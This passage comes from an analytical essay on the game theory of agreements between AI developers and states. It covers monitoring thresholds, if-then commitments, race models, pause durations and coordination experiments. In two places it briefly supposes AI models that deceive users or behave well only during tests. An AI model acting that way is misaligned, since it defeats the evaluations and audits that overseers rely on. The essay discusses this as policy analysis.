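Without monitoring, two developers with L = 10 are in a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone yields 6, joint compliance 5, joint racing 2 and complying alone 0. With monitoring, a developer that tries to race alone is caught with probability m and gets 2. Otherwise it gets 6, so its average is 6 − 4m. At m = 1/4 this average falls to 5, and joint compliance becomes stable. A developer that complies against a racer now averages 2m, because with probability m it catches the racer and races too. At m = 1/2, a developer loses 1 by complying against a racer and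 also loses 1 by racing against a complier, so the threshold is 1/2.

The same calculation for any L gives a threshold of

(30/L − 1) × (1 − m)/(1 + 2m)

Monitoring that works a quarter of the time therefore halves every threshold, and monitoring that works half the time divides it by four.

| L | No monitoring | m = 1/4 | m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always races | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | always races | 0.75 | 0.38 |
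| 16 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

For the pair with L = 16 and L = 24, joint compliance becomes risk-dominant once m exceeds 0.04. For a pair with L = 10, wanting to avoid a catastrophe isn't enough, but checks can lead both parties to comply without changing their view of the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification from enforcement, where enforcement changes the payoffs of cheating. In this example a check does both, because the other party acts on what it learns. If the report came only after the race was over, the developers with L = 10 would race as before. A company with L = 0 has nothing to fear from a joint race, so it would be better off trying to cheat even with a 99% chance of detection. Deterring it would take a fine or some other penalty.

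False alarms make monitoring less useful. If L = 10 and there is a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation will start a race between two complying developers, joint compliance is worth 4.4 instead of 5 and is stable only if m is at least 0.4. A more sensitive inspection may therefore weaken the agreement if it also leads to more false accusations.

### Agreeing on acts without agreeing on reasons

Monitoring requires the parties to agree on what counts as racing, but they may be able to do this without agreeing on why racing is bad. Judges do something similar. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, while leaving the underlying principles open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

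In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. They want people concerned with present harms, such as discrimination, to work with people concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. For instance, both groups could support limits on publishing research that others might misuse, one to protect vulnerable people now and the other to prepare for more powerful systems. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an earlier success.

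Two AI developers might agree, for example, to run a named set of tests before each release. A company with L = 16 and one with L = 24 can sign the same rule, and an inspector can check compliance without asking what either company thinks about extinction. The companies keep their different thresholds, but they can have common knowledge that each ran the tests. They could not check compliance with an agreement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is Stix and Maas's example of a bad agreement. Stix and Maas call it the worst of both worlds because it hides the disagreement and still produces no policy.

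Agreements of this kind are also brittle. Since the parties never worked out why they support the rule, they may not know when one of them will stop supporting it. If new models learned to behave well only during tests, a company that valued the tests as protection against catastrophe might want to replace the tests, while one that valued them because they reassured customers might be content to keep them.

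A rule that everyone can sign may also be too weak for the most worried party. Suppose a weaker standard removes half as much danger, and a lone complier gives up 1 instead of 3. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.15 if both comply, 0.25 if one races and 0.3 if both race. A developer that would lose 12 in a catastrophe (L = 12) would always race under the full standard, but now complies if it puts the chance that the other will comply at 0.67 or higher. A developer with L = 24 complies with the weak standard even if the other races. The agreement holds, but the developer with L = 24 gets only 1.4 from it, compared with −2.2 from a race and 5 from the full standard.

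Whether the worried party should accept weaker rules depends on what else it could get. Stix and Maas warn that settling early on one policy can cut short the discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. Here, both parties would prefer joint compliance with the full standard, which gives the developer with L = 12 5 instead of 3.2. That developer lacks only a reason to keep to the standard, and a one-in-seven chance of timely detection would give it one. The worried party may therefore do better to press for monitoring than to settle for weaker rules.

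### Commitments that wait for evidence

Parties that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree now on what they will do if it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place". X might be the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and Y might be security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six possible future capabilities that could deserve this kind of preparation.

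The disagreement makes such a promise easier to sign. A company that thinks X is decades away expects to give up little, while one that expects X next year gets protection when it thinks it will need it. The difficulty comes when X arrives and keeping the promise requires the skeptical company to give up more than it expected. If a company with L = 10 doubles its estimate of the odds of a catastrophe because X has arrived, it will act as if L were 20, and its threshold will be 1/2. If it instead decides that X was never a good sign of danger, it will still act as if L were 10 and will race unless monitoring stops it. The parties should therefore choose a trigger that the skeptic has said in advance would change its mind.

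They also have to recognize the trigger when it occurs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what triggers for a pause people might have written down in 2020. One plausible trigger was AI that shows what looks like deceptive behavior or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. A skeptic could reply that "looks like" covers everything from a staged laboratory result to a real attempt to deceive, and that nearly meeting a condition isn't the same as meeting it. Both sides could be sincere, and an agreement with that wording would probably fail just when it was supposed to take effect.

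Developers that rely on private judgments may fail to act together even when those judgments are fairly accurate. Suppose the trigger has an even chance of having occurred, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A developer that thinks the trigger has occurred can be only 82% sure that its rival thinks so too. This is too low for A, which needs 87.5%, even if B is certain to act on its own judgment. If both instead accept the published verdict of one tester who is also right 90% of the time, each knows what the other has heard, so they will act together, although the tester will sometimes be wrong.

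The parties must also agree on who bears the burden of proof. Developers could be allowed to continue until the tester shows that a model has capability X, or required to stop until the tester can rule it out. The less worried party will prefer the first rule and the more worried party the second, so they will repeat some of their original disagreement when choosing between them. States negotiating treaties have had to make similar choices about standards of proof.

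### Joining in order of willingness

In a larger group, the parties don't have to join all at once. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions where a person's gain or loss from acting depends on how many others have already acted. His main example is a riot, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows. A person's threshold in his model is the number or proportion of others they must see join first, whereas the assurance threshold is a probability.

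Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually everybody riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

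The same can happen with five AI companies that need to see 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others complying, respectively, before they comply. The most worried company starts, the others follow in turn, and all five comply. If the second company needs to see two others complying instead of one, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and only the first company complies. An observer might conclude that the industry doesn't want an agreement, though four of the five are as willing as before. If the last company had instead refused to comply, the first four would still have complied.

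The position of the gap therefore matters more than the group's average willingness. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, persuading either company with a threshold of 2 to need only one other complier would bring in all five, while persuading the most reluctant company to need three instead of four would not bring in any more companies. The companies could also close the gap with a conditional agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed, because each would then have four others complying.

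Companies can also leave one after another, which Granovetter's simplest model does not cover. Suppose all five companies with thresholds from 0 to 4 are complying, and an inspector finds that the one with a threshold of 1 has cheated. The company that needs four others to comply now sees only three, so it leaves. The company that needs three then sees two and leaves, and the company that needs two sees one and leaves, so only the most worried company still complies. A group that joined step by step may need some slack, such as a rule that members wait before responding to a single violation, though waiting also gives the cheat more time.

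### Costly first moves

The first company to comply also reveals something about itself. Unlike the promises that Aumann discussed, an act can be informative if a company that plans to race would lose too much by doing it. Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when states can use such acts to reassure one another, and applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. His central condition is that trustworthy states must be willing to take more risk for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

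*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a numerical version. Two states play a game twice, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it cheats while the other cooperates, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates while the other cheats. A hostile state gets 2 if it cheats while the other cooperates and 1 if both cooperate. The model multiplies all first-round payoffs by *s*, the size of the first step.

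Let t be the probability that the other state is benign. A hostile state that imitates a benign one in the first round gives up s, whichever type it meets. In return it has a chance t of cheating a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. Imitation doesn't pay if s is larger than 2t. A benign state that cooperates first gains s if its partner is benign, loses s if its partner is hostile, and has a chance t of earning 2 from cooperation later. It will take the risk if

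ts − (1 − t)s + 2t ≥ 0

When t is below 1/2, the first step s can therefore be at most 2t/(1 − 2t). At t = 1/3, any first step between 0.67 and 2 separates the types, but at t = 0.1 the step must be between 0.20 and 0.25. A suitable step always exists, as Kydd argued, but deeply distrustful parties have very little room for error in choosing it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played for money and received new partners and new stakes in each game. As predicted, benign pairs cooperated most often after a medium-sized first step. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so larger steps were better evidence of good intentions. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60–80% of benign pairs still failed to cooperate in the second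 round, even after a medium-sized first step. Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from chief executives or governments, but they knew the exact payoffs and odds, which real rivals don't.

For AI developers, the first step should be one that would hurt a company with a low L much more than a company with a high L. Anthropic's unconditional offer to admit outside evaluators partly fits this description, because evaluators with wide access could expose a company that planned to race. But the risk of leaking trade secrets harms honest and dishonest companies alike, so accepting that risk is weaker evidence of which kind a company is.

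### When sharing evidence does not end the disagreement

Parties that start with different priors can still disagree after sharing everything they know. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new training method is dangerous, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. A joint study produces a result that both consider four times as likely if the method is dangerous as if it is safe. The first developer's estimate rises to about 4% and the second's to 80%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 49 percentage points to 76.

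More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring their estimates closer together. After four such results, the estimates would be about 72% and 99.6%. But this assumes that the parties agree on what each result means. If auditors catch a model deceiving its users, one company may take it as proof that such models are dangerous, and another as proof that audits catch the dangerous ones. Further audits could then move their estimates further apart.

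Different priors also weaken the rule that thresholds summing to less than 1 make joint compliance safe. In the electronic mail game, two developers with L = 24 each have a threshold of 0.25, so their thresholds sum to only 0.5. If each believes that 4% of its own messages fail and 1% of its rival's, each puts the probability that its last message arrived at only 0.19. This is below the threshold, so both race. With a common prior, the two probabilities would have to sum to almost 1, so they couldn't both be this low. A shared record of which messages arrived could correct the developers' beliefs about the failure rates, but they may have no such record to correct their beliefs about each other's intentions.

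Still, the parties can comply without agreeing if each has enough reason of its own. In the training example, the skeptic's estimate almost quadrupled while the disagreement widened. If a developer with L = 10 raised the odds it assigns to a catastrophe by the same proportion throughout the two-developer game, it would act as if L were about 39 and would comply even if it expected its rival to race.

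## Models of AI races and of agreements to slow down

The developers in the examples so far are equally capable, and they are uncertain only about each other's conduct and the danger. Real developers are also unsure how far along their rivals are. Several formal models of AI races examine what happens when developers find this out, and in some of them the race becomes more dangerous.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

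*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster, so e measures the enmity between teams.

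Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster. The chance of a disaster is

- 0 if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33% if each knows only its own
- 42% if both know both

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning at full safety, and cutting corners would endanger a victory it may get anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones give up more safety. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety depends on its lead. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still stay ahead, but with a lead of 0.2 it has to cut its safety to 0.2.

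Even in this model, publishing capabilities sometimes reduces risk. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the three figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so two teams that already know their own capabilities would be safer if they also knew each other's.

The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which luck also matters. Luck matters less as the race's "decisiveness", m, increases. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find that they are close. In this model, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly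 decisive. The atomic bomb shows how ignorance can drive a race. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Neither model contains an agreement, and no team ever sees how much safety a rival has chosen. A developer that knows a rival's capability can judge how close the race is, and so how much it could gain by cutting corners. To know whether its own restraint is being matched, it has to know whether the rival is complying. A company could frighten its competitors into racing by publishing excellent test scores, while an auditor's report that the company had run every agreed safety test, with no scores attached, might reassure them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could sometimes lower the danger by keeping what they know about their capabilities secret, but add in a footnote that this secrecy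 can make it harder to build trust.

### Pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study compliance directly. Their developers race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Safe work costs more. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast in this example, but a disaster may wipe out the winnings of a developer that took risks. If the chance of disaster is above 33%, the pair does better when both work safely, but safe work spreads through the population only if the chance is above 78%. If we ignore the small earnings along the way, then between 33% and 67% the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and between 67% and 78% they face an assurance game with a threshold above 1/2.

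Before the race, each developer may pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can take risks without any penalty. If one breaks its pledge, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while punishing cuts the partner's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. If punishing also slowed the partner by a full point, the partner would stop, which is a good reason to leave the penalty to an institution.

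Between 33% and 78%, pledges with penalties produce more safe work than penalties alone. Below 33%, where taking risks benefits the pair as a whole, pledges mostly leave developers free to take them. A regulator that punished all unsafe work would have to know which range applied, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't. Pledges also work because most developers willing to make one will work unsafely if their partner refuses, so a developer that refuses doesn't win easily.

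This result is less useful for an agreement about catastrophic risk because it assumes that partners see every violation promptly and at no cost, and that the disaster hurts only those who took the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race, states that the risk is "personal" to unsafe players. If a catastrophe would hit everyone, a developer that refuses to pledge endangers those that pledged, so they cannot safely leave it alone. Voluntary pledges therefore look better suited to dangers such as a failed product than to a loss of control over AI.

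### When news of compliance comes late

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that each side immediately sees what the other has done. In its model, two companies advance a technology, and as long as either continues, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company that stops cannot restart. Once the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop. If each learns of it only after a delay, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and remains exposed to a disaster that the rival may cause.

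In their numerical example, a disaster comes after one period of racing on average. If each company is sure that the other is rational, racing forever can be an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average. Distrustful companies need much faster news. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise it will never stop. If news takes more than 2.3 periods, two rational companies can still stop together at an agreed moment, because racing on while waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, waiting for that proof is the better choice, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than 0.56 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement between deeply distrustful parties, even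 though a large improvement would save it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that companies can slow down and speed up again, but that each keeps its newest models hidden for a fixed time before releasing them. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the danger is low, no joint slowdown is stable. When it is high, a slowdown can hold however long models stay hidden. In between, it holds only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators who track a company's internal progress could in effect shorten that period. Because the agreement limits the pace of development, an evaluator has to know something about a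 company's capability to judge whether it is complying. However, the evaluator need only tell the rival whether the company is within the limit.

### How long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain a pause if each can resume work in secret. One country is six months ahead of the other. They agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up.

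At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag. Initially, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to copy, so the last part of its progress must come mostly from its own research.

Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead by cheating. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 if both pause, 0.2 if one advances and 0.4 if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. There are four outcomes for a country:

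- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- it advances alone and the other doesn't respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- both advance: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- it pauses alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers the other's cheating within the response window restarts its own program, and both then get a payoff of 1.0. If monitors catch a cheat with probability q, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, so cheating is no better than pausing when q is at least 0.32.

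In the simpler calculation for the two developers, the probability of detection was given and monitoring was free. Here, monitoring at intensity m catches a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw) and lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A shorter window therefore requires more intense monitoring to reach the same 0.32 probability of detection. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing.

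The window shrinks because the countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it closes the same gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of deterring a cheat | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
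| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.89 months, which is short enough for monitoring to use up the entire gain of 1.5. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Gan also works out how other conditions would move this date.

| Condition | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
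|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | never |
| One month's delay in restarting | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Matched safety research means the follower does as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors confirm it. In the example, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. Pausing becomes worth more, which makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the calculation stops at month 31.8, because from then on the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even at the start.

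A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement to start in the original example, but one could start if monitoring cost half as much. The window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

### Why the countries might still race

Racing by both countries remains an equilibrium even on dates when cooperation is supportable. A country that pauses while its rival advances gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it never does better than it would have by racing from the start. Monitoring can sustain an agreement that both countries expect to hold, but it can't by itself persuade either country that the other will comply.

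Gan's dates are optimistic for countries that doubt each other. With just enough monitoring to deter a cheat, a country that is certain of its rival's compliance gains exactly as much from cheating as from pausing. Its assurance threshold is 1, so any doubt makes it prefer racing. To bring both countries' thresholds down to 1/2 at the start of the pause, monitors would have to catch 42% of cheats instead of 32%, and this monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.24 instead of 0.86. After about month 7, the monitoring needed to catch 42% of the follower's attempts to cheat would reduce each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

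In the model, every finding is also true and public. Both countries therefore learn of a violation at the same time, which removes the problem of private messages, and there are no false alarms. Gan acknowledges that private monitoring and false findings would need a richer model.

Gan's numbers deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would also dispute the order of the payoffs, because they deny that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Gan's game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the underlying simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months falls behind and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6.

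The dates are especially sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. In the scenario that supplied the calibration, racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

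The model's monitoring cost includes only resources, not what a country's military or companies might lose by letting inspectors in, which has often been the harder obstacle in arms control. The model also assumes that engineers can build the monitoring at all. The plan in the AI Futures Project's scenario calls for a five-year pause, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the original example. Even if every date is wrong, anyone proposing a pause that long needs a reason to expect that monitoring will become faster or cheaper as computing power grows.

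## Laboratory experiments on common knowledge and coordination

The theorems and models so far describe parties that always work out their best choice. Experimenters have had people play similar games for money, varying what the players knew, how many had to cooperate and whether they could make promises.

### Private messages and loudspeakers

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from a few levels of shared knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. They paired participants as a butcher and a baker in an online market. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to make hot dogs with the other, which paid more if both tried.

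In one experiment, some players learned that working together would benefit them, but not whether their partner knew this. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. In the common-knowledge condition, everyone heard the information over a loudspeaker. In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15% of players with private knowledge tried to cooperate, compared with about 50% of those with shared knowledge and 85% of those with common knowledge.

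Half of the players took the risk after only one or two levels of shared knowledge, and the loudspeaker announcement persuaded many of the rest. But the players learned from it only that cooperation would pay. The equivalent for two AI companies would be a public finding that a safeguard works, which would not show whether either company is using it.

People also seem to understand what makes an event public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants thought one guard could justifiably hold a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When each guard saw the spill without seeing the other, 17.5% still thought so, although neither guard had any evidence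 about what the other knew. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. An AI company that privately receives good news about a rival could also assume too quickly that the rival knows the company has received it.

### Common knowledge in groups of six

Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, studied larger groups. Each member of a group of six received $0.30 and could keep it or put it into a common pot. If enough members contributed, the researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six. Otherwise the contributors lost their money.

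The required number of contributors was two, four or six. When it was six, the players were in an assurance game. A contributor got $0.60 if the other five contributed and nothing if any of them didn't, while a player who didn't contribute kept $0.30 regardless. The assurance threshold was therefore 1/2.

With common knowledge, all the players knew that everyone had read the same instructions. With private knowledge, they knew the required number but couldn't be sure that the others did. Deutchman's *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (2023) gives the share who contributed in three experiments:

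| Experiment | Participants | Private knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,252 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,859 | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | 1,469 | 78% | 83% |

The effect appeared all three times but was far smaller than in the butcher and baker game. One reason may be that many people would have contributed regardless of what they knew. In the first experiment, half of the players contributed even in a version with no required number, where they got back only $0.10 for each $0.30 they gave.

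A small effect on individuals can matter more when everyone has to cooperate. In the version of the first experiment that required six contributors, 65% of players contributed with private knowledge and 78% with common knowledge. In randomly formed groups, all six would contribute about 8% of the time with private knowledge and 23% with common knowledge, so most groups would fail even with common knowledge. Players who contributed with common knowledge trusted the others more than the facts justified, because the chance that the other five would all contribute was 29%, and contributing was worthwhile only if that chance was at least 50%.

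Players with common knowledge predicted that more of the others would contribute, and were more confident in their predictions. Once Deutchman controlled for the predicted number, the type of knowledge no longer had a significant effect on players' own contributions. This fits the theory that common knowledge works by changing what people expect others to do. But some players may have first decided what to do themselves and then predicted that others would do the same.

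### When a public announcement adds little

In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had 90 students in Rome play a game in which two people each choose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lower number largely determines what both earn. Two players who choose 7 get 13 each, and two who choose 1 get 7 each. A player who chooses 7 while the other chooses 1 gets only 1. The students played 13 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and earned €13.50 on average.

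From the fourth round on, some students received advice to choose 7. The share of pairs in which both did so depended on how the advice arrived:

- no advice: 14%
- advice on each player's own screen: 27%
- advice that players also forwarded to their partner, who confirmed reading it: 52%
- advice that the experimenter read aloud to everyone: 29%

The public announcement did hardly better than private advice and much worse than the exchange of messages. This may be partly because the experimenter made the announcement only once, while students exchanged messages every round. But the gap was already there in the first round with advice, when 80% of the students who had exchanged messages chose 7, against 60% of those who had only heard the announcement. Forwarding the advice may also have felt like making a promise. The groups were small (26 students exchanged messages and 18 heard the announcement),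 so the ranking could change in a larger study. The result is some evidence that two parties can coordinate through confirmed messages, even though the electronic mail game suggests they may not.

Public information also made less difference than theory predicts when players were estimating a common payoff. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had players decide whether to join a speculative attack, which would succeed only if enough of them joined. Some groups had common information about the payoff, while in others each player had a private estimate. The theory of global games predicts that private estimates lead to a single outcome, whereas common information could make behavior erratic.

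Heinemann and colleagues found that they could predict the point at which players would coordinate about equally well with common and private information. With common information, players came somewhat closer to the outcome that was best for all of them. A single published estimate of AI's dangers might therefore help developers a little, without making them less predictable. But developers might not rely on it fully. Heinemann reports that players kept using their private signals even in a game that rewarded only coordination, and so never coordinated completely.

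### When one low contributor sets the result

The effort game the students in Rome played comes from an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). With more players, the lowest number anyone in the group chooses determines the outcome. Devetag and colleagues compare it to preparing an aircraft, which can't leave until the slowest crew has finished. A safety agreement has the same structure if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone.

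In Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, large groups that played repeatedly always fell to the lowest effort. Pairs who stayed together learned to choose the highest effort, but pairs who changed partners every round didn't settle on any level. A handful of AI companies that deal with one another for years keep the same partners, as the fixed pairs did, but there are more than two of them, as in the large groups.

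Later experiments used advice to try to help the larger groups coordinate. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2009) let earlier players advise the players who replaced them. Groups reached the best outcome only when the experimenter read the advice aloud. When the players could all read the same advice, and knew that they all could, they still ended up at the worst outcome. The advice was technically common knowledge, but a player could doubt whether the others had paid attention. This is a practical reason to present inspection results at a meeting rather than post them on a website.

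Reading advice aloud doesn't always work, however. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2010) found that groups of five whose members changed every round failed to coordinate even after hearing the advice, and succeeded only when the experimenters publicly announced a larger bonus for doing so. Groups whose members stayed the same generally coordinated without help.

Incentives may need to be public. Charness describes an experiment by Cachon and Camerer (1996) in which a group's median choice affected everyone's earnings. The experimenters changed the payoffs so that players could make money only if the median was high. Choices rose when the change was common knowledge but not when each player learned of it privately. If the same holds for AI, a regulator that privately threatens each company with a fine may achieve less than one that announces the fine to all of them.

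### Whether people keep promises

Cooper and colleagues (1992) let players exchange messages before a game in which the safe choice paid 800 and the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. In the second half of the session, both players made the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message, and 90% when both could.

Charness points out that these figures don't test Aumann's argument that promises convey nothing in some assurance games. In Cooper's game, a player who makes the safe choice gets 800 whatever the other does, so has no reason to mislead anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) changed the payoffs so that a player who chose safety earned more if the other took the risk. Players still promised to take the risk 81% of the time, but they took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. In most pairs,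 at least one player still chose safety.

Charness got much better results with 252 students in Barcelona, who earned about $10 each. In each round, one member of a pair could send the other a written note stating which choice they intended to make. Charness used three sets of payoffs, with assurance thresholds of 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8, and also tried a prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the assurance game, senders had to choose before writing the note, and receivers knew this.

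| Condition | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that senders kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no notes | – | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, note before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Promises were informative when senders wrote them before choosing. With these notes, pairs did about equally well at all three thresholds, so a promise could be enough even at a threshold of 7/8. Without them, cooperation declined over the ten rounds.

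Reversing the order made promises much less reliable, although in theory the order shouldn't matter. Of the six groups that played this version, two cooperated almost throughout, two almost never did and two were still divided at the end. Charness suggests that the reversed order makes people more aware of the sender's interest in being believed. This is a reason for AI companies to make pledges before they fix their budgets and training schedules.

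Charness also repeated the game from Clark and colleagues with notes from only one player, and 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. Perhaps two simultaneous promises are harder to interpret than one, or people trust a handwritten note more than a message on a screen. The students may also have differed in how much they expected others to believe them. Charness couldn't tell which explanation was right, so the 86% may not be typical of promises in general.

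The prisoner's dilemma result comes from only 18 students, but it is hard to dismiss. Senders broke nine out of ten promises, even though cheating a cooperative partner paid only 30 pesetas (about 20 cents) more than cooperating. If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, pledges without penalties will probably do very little.

### Attitudes to risk

Experimenters usually measure a person's attitude to risk by offering gambles with known odds. By this measure, the cautious choice in a stag hunt is to hunt hare, and the cautious choice in AI development is to race rather than risk complying alone. These experiments are therefore evidence about how much exposure to rivals a party will accept. A developer that is very cautious about catastrophe might choose to comply.

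In one stag-hunt experiment, players who learned their opponent's attitude to risk made choices that depended on that attitude but not on their own. This is what the theory of assurance would suggest if players mainly wanted to know whether the other would cooperate. The result also means that a reputation for being nervous about rivals could do harm, because others may expect a nervous party to defect and so defect first themselves.

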